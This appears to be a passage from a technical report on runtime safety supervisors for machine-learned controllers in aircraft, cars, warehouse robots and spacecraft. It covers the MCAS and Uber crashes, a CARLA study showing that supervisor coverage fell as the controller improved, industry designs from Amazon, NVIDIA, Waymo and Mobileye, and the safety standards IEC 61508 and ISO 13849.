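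On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to correct it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

Boeing added MCAS to adjust the aircraft's handling, so it was not fully a supervisor, but it could work against the pilots in the same way. The redesigned version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. MCAS will now sometimes be unavailable when it would have helped, but this is a good trade-off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

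### Why people switch supervisors off

The risk expression treats the two kinds of error separately, but false interventions can lead to missed interventions, because people disable devices that keep interrupting their work. Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily.

Bypassing a supervisor for even a small fraction of the time can greatly increase the number of dangerous errors that go unchecked. In the earlier example, the warehouse robot's network made 1,000 dangerous errors per million hours, and the well-separated supervisor missed at most 1.1 of them. If workers tape over the scanner for 1 per cent of the operating time, about 10 more errors go unchecked, and the total rises to about 11. Halving needless stops could therefore improve safety more than further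 improving the supervisor's logic, if it persuaded workers to leave the scanner uncovered.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber had delayed one protection and switched off others.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

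For the next second, the software was designed not to brake. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

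Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If the car had braked that hard as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 miles per hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. Removing only the delay before braking would have made little difference so late in the sequence.

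Needless braking can be dangerous on a public road. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed a false alarm.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between competing commands.

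Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

With the Volvo system off and Uber's braking delayed, the car depended on its human operator. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

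Uber later made the Volvo protections available while its software was driving, so the two systems could be made to work together. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. That would be a large improvement in one known situation, but it does not show what new mistakes the software might make or whether the Volvo system would catch them.

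### A better controller in a less safe car

Developers might hope to test a supervisor once and then improve the controller as often as they like. They could measure the supervisor's coverage, the share of the controller's dangerous errors that it turns into a safe outcome, and calculate

accident rate = controller's error rate × (1 − coverage)

If the monitor's coverage stayed the same, every improvement to the controller would make the machine safer. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether coverage does stay the same. They knew of no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor.

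The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands, saved at five stages of its training. The supervisor contained no machine learning. It used a simulated lidar to find objects, estimated their relative speed from two successive measurements, and braked when the car came too close to stop.

Each version of the network drove in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first let the network drive alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each drive with the supervisor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard.

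The table shows the results, averaged over the four levels of traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The stage 5 network crashed 31 per cent less often than the stage 2 network when each ran alone, but 13 per cent more often when each ran with the supervisor. With the supervisor, it did worse at every level of traffic. A developer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, but the actual rate was 0.174.

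Over 1,000 kilometres, the stage 2 network would cause about 603 crashes, of which the supervisor would prevent 449. The stage 5 network would cause 418, of which the supervisor would prevent 244. Training made the car less safe because it removed about 205 crashes that the supervisor could have prevented anyway and added about 20 that it could not. To keep the car as safe as it was at stage 2, the supervisor would have had to prevent more than 63 per cent of the stage 5 network's crashes.

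The supervised car was still safer than the unsupervised one at every stage. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that this effect can occur and do not claim to know how common it is. The simulated car was very immature and, without the supervisor, crashed about every two kilometres even at its best. They tested only five stages of training and did not consider how severe the crashes were. The method also ruled out accidents caused by the supervisor, such as those from braking in front of another vehicle, so the results do not include all the harm that false interventions can do.

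They also ask whether using the supervisor's alarms in training would make the problem worse, and it plausibly could. If training penalises a network every time the supervisor intervenes, the network learns to avoid the situations that the supervisor recognises but is not penalised for errors that the supervisor misses.

### Guarantees that survive an update

Many engineers choose a separate supervisor because it lets them change the controller. According to a catalogue description, an ASTM standard for run-time supervision of aircraft allows upgrades "without requiring recertification of the entire system". *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only a robot's recovery mode. Its method does not interfere with the main controller as long as a certified switch to that mode is still possible, and it needs an accurate model of the robot only in recovery mode.

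These results are consistent with the CARLA experiment. If its assumptions hold, a proof that the supervisor prevents a certain kind of accident applies to every controller, including one that deliberately steers at people. Coverage, by contrast, is an average over the errors that a particular controller makes. The supervisor in CARLA had no such proof and missed at least a quarter of the crashes at every stage.

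Littlewood and Rushby's bound is less sensitive to updates than a calculation based on coverage, because it assumes that an imperfect supervisor catches nothing. Retraining the network leaves PB1 unchanged as long as the supervisor and its job remain the same, but developers must re-estimate FA and M1. If a new version of the warehouse robot's network also uses the supervisor's scanner, the robot may drive better, but a faulty scanner could then give bad data to both the network and the supervisor.

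An update can also break an assumption behind the proof. The rover described earlier had small side zones because its network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. A retrained network that commanded higher speeds could drive the rover into a wall before the supervisor stopped it, even with the supervisor unchanged.

Some supervisors use thresholds calibrated on recordings of the old controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) shows how to adjust such a threshold when the controller changes. Suppose engineers record how far a robot strays from its predicted path in 1,000 runs and want a limit that at least 90 per cent of future runs will stay within. To be 95 per cent confident, they set the limit at the 939th smallest value. If they can show that the update makes the robot stray at most 20 centimetres further in any run, they add 20 centimetres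 to the limit and the guarantee still holds.

Finding that maximum change is the hard part. Engineers may be able to calculate it for a small adjustment to a simple controller. But retraining a large neural network can change its behaviour greatly in a few scenes and hardly at all in most others, so new recordings may be the only practical option.

### Controllers that adapt while running

Some controllers change continuously during operation, rather than in separate updates that can each be tested. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a spacecraft controller that infers faults in the actuators, the parts that turn or push the craft, and compensates for them. In simulation, the controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction, while a conventional controller with no information about the faults recovered from none.

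A supervisor can easily mistake this kind of recovery for a failure. If a thruster pushes the wrong way, the controller's first correction makes the error larger, and the controller needs to observe this to identify the fault. Shojaei found that a supervisor that switches to a safe mode and stays there can suppress even a capable controller. The records may then make the controller look worse than it is, because nobody finds out whether it would have recovered. Engineers can find out by replaying the same situation in a simulator without the supervisor.

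Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline, calibrated statistically much like the alarm thresholds described earlier. The supervisor accounts for the adaptation and intervenes if the craft has not recovered by then. With this rule, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the supervisor still caught failures to recover.

The deadline may not hold for faults unlike the examples used to set it. When Shojaei tested faults outside the range used in training, a retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of them. Waiting also has to be safe. A spacecraft far from any obstacle may have time to wait, but the warehouse robot and a person walking towards it get 3.6 metres closer in one second, which is more than the protective distance.

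### What to test after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the controller and supervisor together every time the learned component changes. Developers don't have to repeat every test, because if the machine's hardware, speed and load stay the same, updating the network does not change the braking distance, the wiring of the emergency stop or a proof about the supervisor's code. An update can change the results in the table below, which depend on the controller.

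| Result to check again | How an update could change it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The remaining errors fall in the supervisor's blind spots | Collect the new network's crashes in simulation and replay each with the supervisor |
| Errors from shared elements | The network starts to use the supervisor's sensor or processor | Trace all inputs and connections again, then disable each shared part in turn |
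| False interventions | The network drives closer to obstacles and triggers more stops | Count needless stops on ordinary routes and check whether workers bypass the supervisor |
| Assumptions about commands | The network asks for higher speeds or sharper turns | Compare its commands with the limits used to design the supervisor |
| Calibrated thresholds and deadlines | The old recordings no longer represent the machine's behaviour | Record new runs, or add a margin if engineers can justify one |
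| Handover to the fallback | The supervisor takes over at higher speeds or in less stable positions | Force a handover at the most difficult moments of each task |

Coverage becomes harder to measure as the controller improves. Suppose testers find only 50 dangerous errors in a new version and the supervisor catches 45 of them. Measured coverage is 90 per cent, but true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent, so the supervisor could be missing between 3 and 22 per cent of dangerous errors. Testers can find more errors by making the simulated scenes harder, but the mix of errors will then differ from that in normal use.

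A developer with so little evidence can release the update with a lower speed limit. At 1 metre per second, the warehouse robot needs a protective distance of 1.44 metres instead of 3.14. If the supervisor still acts at the longer distance, it has 1.7 metres to spare for errors the tests missed. That margin does not help if the scanner cannot detect a person at all, so the developer should test those cases before the robot shares an aisle with anyone.

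## Supervisors in current robots, vehicles and aircraft

Companies usually publish more about how they design their supervisors than about how often those supervisors fail. The design descriptions are still useful because they often show which parts the controller and supervisor share, and therefore where one fault could disable both.

### Amazon's proposal for warehouse robots

In March 2026, Gianpiero Negri, who heads robot safety at Amazon Robotics, proposed a supervisor for machines much like the warehouse robot in earlier examples. His paper, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), starts with a basic robot that carries shelving at up to 2 metres per second and works around people day and night. A neural network combines data from a lidar and a depth camera to find people and obstacles. The robot's existing safety check has only two settings,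 normal driving and emergency stop. The robot cannot detect when conditions no longer resemble the network's training data.

Negri looked for hazards with STPA, a method that examines how a machine's commands could be unsafe as well as how its parts could break. A stop command is unsafe if it comes too late, for example, and a command to resume driving is unsafe if someone is still 0.8 metres away. In several of the resulting scenarios, no part of the robot is broken:

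- Workers wear yellow vests that did not appear in the training data, and the robot doesn't stop for them.
- The warehouse lighting becomes bluer. Over three months, the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent, so it makes more than four times as many errors, and no alarm goes off.
- The operator runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20. Delays grow from 22 to 180 milliseconds, in which time a robot at full speed travels an extra 32 centimetres.
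- A passing robot blocks the lidar's view for 67 milliseconds, just as a person steps into the blind spot.
- Radio interference wipes out an emergency stop command. The watchdog doesn't trip, and because the robot never confirms that it has received a command, nobody notices the loss.

These are scenarios and not recorded accidents, so the figures illustrate the hazards without measuring how common they are.

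The proposal limits the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. These limits would suit the warehouse robot, whose protective distances at those speeds are 1.44 and 0.78 metres without the margin. The stopping rule looks weaker. Once the robot detects a person within its braking distance, it must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, and always within 150. If "braking distance" has its usual meaning, the robot would by then be too close to stop in time, even for a person standing still.

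The new supervisor has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy, delays and failing sensors. A predictor estimates risks a little way ahead, and a decision engine responds by changing the driving mode, reducing the speed or triggering an emergency stop. If the monitor detects unfamiliar or degraded inputs, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. A robot with the warehouse robot's brakes could travel about 3.4 metres in those two seconds and still meet the target.

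The robot has to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the supervisor resends the command up to three times. This works for brief interference, but interference lasting longer than 50 milliseconds could block all four copies. The supervisor would then have evidence that the robot had not received the command, but no way to stop the robot. The robot would still need a timer that stops it when messages cease, like the one described earlier for wireless stop buttons.

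A more basic weakness is that Negri gives the supervisor no sensor of its own for detecting people. The speed limits, stop command and risk prediction all rely on the learned perception to locate them. Its target is to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. Checks on sensor health, delays and message delivery don't depend on recognising people. The check for unfamiliar inputs could detect a change in lighting, but a yellow vest in an otherwise ordinary aisle may alter the image too little to trigger it. The robot also keeps its old proximity check. If that check uses raw lidar distances, it could stop the robot for a worker the network has missed, but the proposal does not specify the check's input.

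The proposal marks all eight of its safety requirements as satisfied, which means only that some part of the design is responsible for each. Development was still in progress in March 2026, and Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month trial with 120. If the robots in the pilot ran continuously without a dangerous failure, the pilot would show with 95 per cent confidence that such failures happen less than once in 2,400 hours of operation. The same result in the longer trial would raise that to about 175,000 hours. In a fleet of a million robots, the scale Negri has in mind, one failure per 175,000 hours would still mean almost six an hour.

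### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Other robot makers can buy parts of a supervisor. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, safety software and an inspection service. Agility was the first company to adopt elements of it, for its humanoid robot Digit.

NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer runs large learned models. It also contains what NVIDIA calls a safety island, which has its own power, clocks and connections (James 2026, *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*). An overloaded or frozen model should therefore not stop the safety program running there. But according to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*, the island is part of the Thor chip, so physical damage to the chip could disable both the model and the safety program. The design also provides for a separate safety microcontroller, which receives reports of hardware faults.

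Agility is using the computer and software in its own system for detecting people. Responses such as Digit's crouch depend on that system. The safety island protects the processing of the information used for detection but does not make the information correct.

Halos can also use cameras mounted in the building. In a technical account of the system, NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's onboard sensors may treat the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, which slows the forklift to a crawl or stops it. Learned models therefore track people and vehicles through the external cameras and report events, such as a worker entering the loading area, to a simple program on the safety island. The program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, and restores it when a worker enters.

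The program is deterministic, but its inputs come from learned models. A missed detection is especially dangerous because the program can then switch off the onboard protection that might have caught the error.

NVIDIA's main safeguard is another monitor, which restores the onboard protection when it detects blocked cameras, dropped connections, dim lighting or other unfamiliar conditions. This is the right default, but a model can also miss a person in a clear, familiar-looking image. The software that combines the camera reports may add to the risk, because it discards late reports and forwards only those with high confidence. Muting a safety system should require high confidence, but an uncertain sighting of a worker should be enough to restore it. Developers can adjust these rules, and could also put a light curtain across the entrance to the loading area, which would restore the protection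 without any learned model.

The published evidence mostly concerns hardware and engineering processes. NVIDIA cites more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip and assessments by outside certification companies, one of which inspected the forklift example as a concept. None of this measures how often the system fails to detect a person. NVIDIA's own accredited laboratory inspects how customers have integrated Halos, and an outside body then decides whether to certify the finished robot.

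### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two complete sets of driving software from NVIDIA. One is an end-to-end learned model, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The other is a conventional system with separate stages for perception and planning, which NVIDIA built to be traceable. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a speech that nobody can drive the learned system long enough to know that it is perfectly safe (Rev transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Butler and Finelli made much the same argument about software in 1991.

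NVIDIA has given different accounts of how the two systems work together. Huang said an evaluator lets the learned system drive when confidence is high and switches to the conventional system when it is not. NVIDIA's Ali Kani gave another account to Ksenia Se, who writes the newsletter Turing Post, during a test drive. He said the learned system may find a gap in traffic and plan to turn right at a red light, but the conventional system blocks the turn if a sign forbids it.

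The car may well use both the evaluator's confidence and a veto, but the veto is safer. If the evaluator's confidence comes from the learned model, an overconfident model will keep control when it is most dangerous. A veto works however confident the model is, as long as the conventional system has detected the sign.

The learned driving model and its supervisor may both miss a sign for the same reason, such as glare on the camera that should read it. In Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But according to Se, the CLA relies mainly on cameras, with radar and ultrasonic sensors and apparently no lidar. Huang mentions two processors in the car but does not specify whether each system has its own. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks" on the learned model but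 does not explain what makes them independent.

The CLA's human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. This adds a third layer of protection, though the Uber crash showed how unreliable such supervision can be. NVIDIA's planned design for driverless cars adds lidar and uses two computers, both more powerful than the CLA's, so that one still works if the other fails.

Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme, named the CLA the best performer of 2025, when it tested 49 models. Its tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but they do not measure how many of the learned system's errors the conventional one catches. Kani also reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland assessed the software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. On the test drive, Se found the car smooth but noticed some needless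 braking and hesitation.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver on board, so they must detect their own errors. A learned model proposes a path, and a separate validation layer checks it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as independent and "AI-based". The layer compares every path with physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

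An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), casts some doubt on that independence. Waymo builds its driving software from a large foundation model that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The model's last stage generates both paths for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". The smaller models on board have a similar structure. If the validation layer relies on these signals and the model has failed to detect a cyclist, the layer may approve a path that would hit the cyclist. The layer may have other inputs that would prevent this, but neither post describes any.

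Waymo derives its driving model and its testing tools from the same foundation model. The testing tools include a simulator and the Critic, a model that looks for bad driving. Waymo presents the Critic as a way to keep the driving model from "grading its own homework". The Critic may catch errors of judgement, but the driving model, the simulator and the Critic could all miss a type of object that the foundation model represents poorly.

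The results on the road are much stronger than anything available for robots. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. In December 2025, after well over 100 million of those miles, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This result is for the whole car, so it doesn't show how many dangerous paths the validation layer blocked or missed.

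Developers can measure such a layer's contribution by running the same scenes with and without it. *SafetyNet* (2021) did this in simulation for a learned planner with a rule-based fallback. The fallback reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but the car drove too passively 29.5 per cent more often. With the fallback, collisions stayed close to zero however well trained the planner was. In the CARLA experiment, by contrast, the supervisor caught a smaller share of crashes as the network improved. One likely reason for the difference is that SafetyNet's rules compared each planned path with the predicted positions of already detected vehicles, whereas the CARLA supervisor had to find the obstacles itself.

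### The case for a single learned system

Some developers put much more trust in one learned system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies whose neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla also relies on cameras alone.

End-to-end training has technical advantages. In a conventional system, the perception stage passes the planner a simplified list of objects, and the planner cannot recover what the list leaves out. A pedestrian who glances at the traffic and leans forward may be about to cross, but the list gives only their position and speed. As Se explains, end-to-end training lets a model keep more of this information and drive more naturally. The model may also handle rare situations that don't fit into any one stage, and it can improve with more data, without engineers writing a rule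 for each new situation.

Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and argues that data should determine what matters instead of "brittle human priors". But it objects to systems that have no separate check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo benefits commercially if regulators and the public accept that standard. Axios considers the debate unsettled.

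End-to-end driving would keep most of its advantages if a supervisor monitored the learned controller. The stronger argument against a supervisor is that a simple one may overrule a controller that has interpreted the scene correctly. SafetyNet's more passive driving shows that this drawback can be substantial. But without a supervisor, safety depends on the learned system being right in every dangerous situation, which road testing cannot establish in advance. Camera-only cars pose another difficulty, because even a separate supervisor would have to use cameras unless the manufacturer gave it a different sensor.

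### Mobileye's driving rules

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, separates errors of judgement from errors of perception. For judgement, it uses formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define when a car is driving dangerously. They cover matters such as cutting in, right of way and places with a limited view. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

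d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the car covers during its response time, ρ, if it accelerates at the highest possible rate, a. The third term is its braking distance at a deceleration of b, which it must be able to achieve. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front at a deceleration of B, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

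Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the designers assume that the car in front will brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, the minimum distance falls to about 15 metres. Both results follow from the formula, but only the longer distance protects passengers if the car in front makes an emergency stop.

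The rules also need correct information about other vehicles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced them, estimates that validating a perception system by testing alone would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It proposes three perception systems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with a probability of at most p, then

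P(the majority misses it) ≤ 3cp²

The number c limits how much more often two systems fail together than they would if they were independent. With p at 1 in 100,000 per hour and c at 1, the limit is 3 in 10 billion. If c is 1,000, it rises to 3 in 10 million.

Testing each system for about 300,000 hours without a miss would support the value of p. Showing by testing that c is at most 1,000 would take about 30 million hours without two particular systems failing together, so engineers would have to justify c in some other way.

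In a later design, one channel uses cameras and the other uses radar and lidar. Mobileye says each channel builds its own model of the surroundings and applies the driving rules to it. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that can drive on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. These cars are better evidence than a diagram that the channels are separate, because neither car could use the other channel's perception. However, both channels follow the same rules, so a mistaken assumption about braking in those rules would affect both. Heavy spray from a lorry could also obscure the road for cameras and lidar at once.

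When two separate channels disagree, the car needs a way to choose between them. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) explains that braking whenever any of three sensors requests it would triple needless braking. A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question but not for choosing a path, where three systems may give three different answers. Mobileye instead uses a primary system, a guardian that checks it and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects the primary system's output, so a failure requires errors in at least two of the three. This design is close to the Simplex architecture described earlier.

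Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March 2026. The recommendation is a judgement about how the company manages safety and does not measure how often the two channels fail together.

### The F-16 and its ground-collision system

The most successful supervisor with public results is Auto GCAS, which monitors a human pilot and pulls an F-16 away from the ground. It has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the difference probably reflects one more rescue. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the pilots, in separate incidents in January and July 2020, almost certainly survived only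 because the software took over.

These rescues prevented the type of crash that kills the most F-16 pilots. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths to controllable aircraft flying into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk.

Auto GCAS works well partly because it has little in common with the pilot. Acceleration can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cloud can disorient the pilot, but neither affects a computer. The system uses satellite positioning and digital terrain maps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so it does not need to recognise a mountain. However, it relies on the same engine and flight controls as the pilot, and an error in the terrain map could stop it from detecting a hazard. Pilots can override a false intervention,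 but they must be conscious and judge the situation correctly.

To calculate the system's failure rate, analysts would need to count both its rescues and the crashes it should have prevented in aircraft that had it. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this type. In one series of flight tests, it performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours. Even if all of them succeeded, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system fails less than once in about 530 recoveries under similar conditions. Later experience is more varied, since more than 600 F-16s had the system by around 2020, according to Defence Blog, and the F-35 has had it since 2019.

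Learned controllers have also flown under supervision. The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. Machine-learning programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Automatic limits could take control away from the program, and safety pilots on board could disconnect it. With these protections in place, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which would be very hard to justify if the new software were the only thing keeping the aircraft safe. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the program during the dogfights. This is encouraging for the program but provides little evidence about whether the protections work, because a supervisor that never has to act could have an unnoticed fault.

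### Shared elements compared

The table lists what the controller and its check have in common in each design. "Possibly" marks elements that the published descriptions leave unclear.

| Design | What drives | What checks, and what it can do | Shared elements | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon proposal | Learned perception and a path planner | Supervisor that changes mode, slows or stops the robot | Detection of people, lidar and depth camera | Targets, no results |
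| Forklift with Halos | The forklift's own controller | Program that stops or slows the forklift, or mutes its onboard safety system | Few sensors, but external learned perception can disable the onboard protection | Inspected concept |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | End-to-end learned model | Conventional system that blocks actions or takes over, and a human driver | Cameras and radar, possibly processors | Euro NCAP tests and outside assessments, no coverage figure |
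| Waymo robotaxi | Learned model | Validation layer that rejects unsafe paths | Sensors, possibly the foundation model's list of objects | More than 200 million miles for the whole car |
| Mobileye's two channels | Camera channel as the main system | Radar and lidar channel, with formal rules that restrict both | Driving rules, bad weather | Two development cars and a review of safety management |
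| F-16 with Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Computer that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up | Engine, flight controls, possibly navigation data | 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved |

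## What safety standards and laws require

Current standards and laws do not ban learned models from performing safety functions, but they require evidence that is fairly easy to produce for a laser scanner and a relay and very hard to produce for a neural network. A machine is therefore much easier to approve if the learned model only drives it and conventional equipment performs the safety functions.

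### Integrity and performance levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4). ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machinery, uses five performance levels (PL a to e). In both, a more serious hazard needs a higher level, and each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Integrity level | Average time between dangerous failures, for functions in frequent use | Chance of failing when needed, for functions in use at most once a year |
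|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | – |
| b | SIL 1 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| c | SIL 1 | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| d | SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| e | SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| none | SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

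The last column applies only to integrity levels. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires PL d for detecting people, so the warehouse robot's stop function would need that level. The limit applies to the whole function, so the failure rates of its parts are added together. If the scanner fails dangerously 0.1 times per million hours, the relay 0.01 times and the brakes 0.3 times, the total is 0.41, which is within PL d. With cheaper brakes that fail dangerously 1.5 times per million hours, the function drops to PL c, and a better scanner can't bring it back to PL d.

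These figures cover random hardware failures. Nobody can count design mistakes this way, so the standards control them through methods such as written specifications, reviews and tests. When a neural network overlooks a crouching worker, no hardware has failed, so the figures do not include the miss. A learned detector could run on a computer that meets PL d and still miss one person in a hundred.

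If the PL d limit is applied to those misses, a robot that meets ten people an hour could overlook no more than one person in 10 million. Testers would need about 30 million encounters without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A laser scanner avoids most of this testing because its detection depends on a few physical properties. Its product standard, IEC 61496-3, sets test objects of a given size, including a black one that reflects only 1.8 per cent of the light. No comparable set of test objects could represent everything a camera might see.

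### Shared causes and separation

ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist to address failures with a shared cause. A design with two channels must score at least 65 points out of 100. Physical separation earns 15 points, using different technologies earns 20, and protection against contamination and electrical interference earns 25. A design could meet the minimum without any points for separation or different technologies, because the other measures total exactly 65. The checklist suits relays and wiring but has no entry for training data.

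IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating the beta factor, the share of failures that disable both units in a duplicated pair. It also lets designers claim one safety integrity level higher for two combined parts than for either alone, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Two neural networks with similar training data would have trouble meeting that condition, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

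The most important rule for supervisors is that when one system performs several functions, all of its software must meet the requirements of the most demanding function, unless the developers can show that the others cannot interfere with it. If the warehouse robot's stop program ran on the neural network's computer, and the developers had not shown that the network could not interfere with it, the network would also have to meet the requirements for the stop function. Moving the stop program to its own processor removes that requirement.

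### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508, which dates from 2010, has a table that rates software design techniques. The table gives no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

This entry covers only programs that use AI to work out a response to faults while the machine is running, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in general. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify the choice and the safety assessor agrees.

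The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle. Developers following it have to write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. That tracing is a problem for a neural network because it has no line of code for recognising a crouching worker. Experts have been working on a third edition for several years, and in the meantime ISO and IEC have published separate guidance on AI.

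### Sorting uses of AI by role and verifiability

That guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's stated purpose is to help developers use AI appropriately as part of safety functions, so it does not rule out such use. But a technical report only provides information and sets no requirements that a product could comply with.

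TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role, which it calls the usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a running safety function | A network decides whether to stop for a person |
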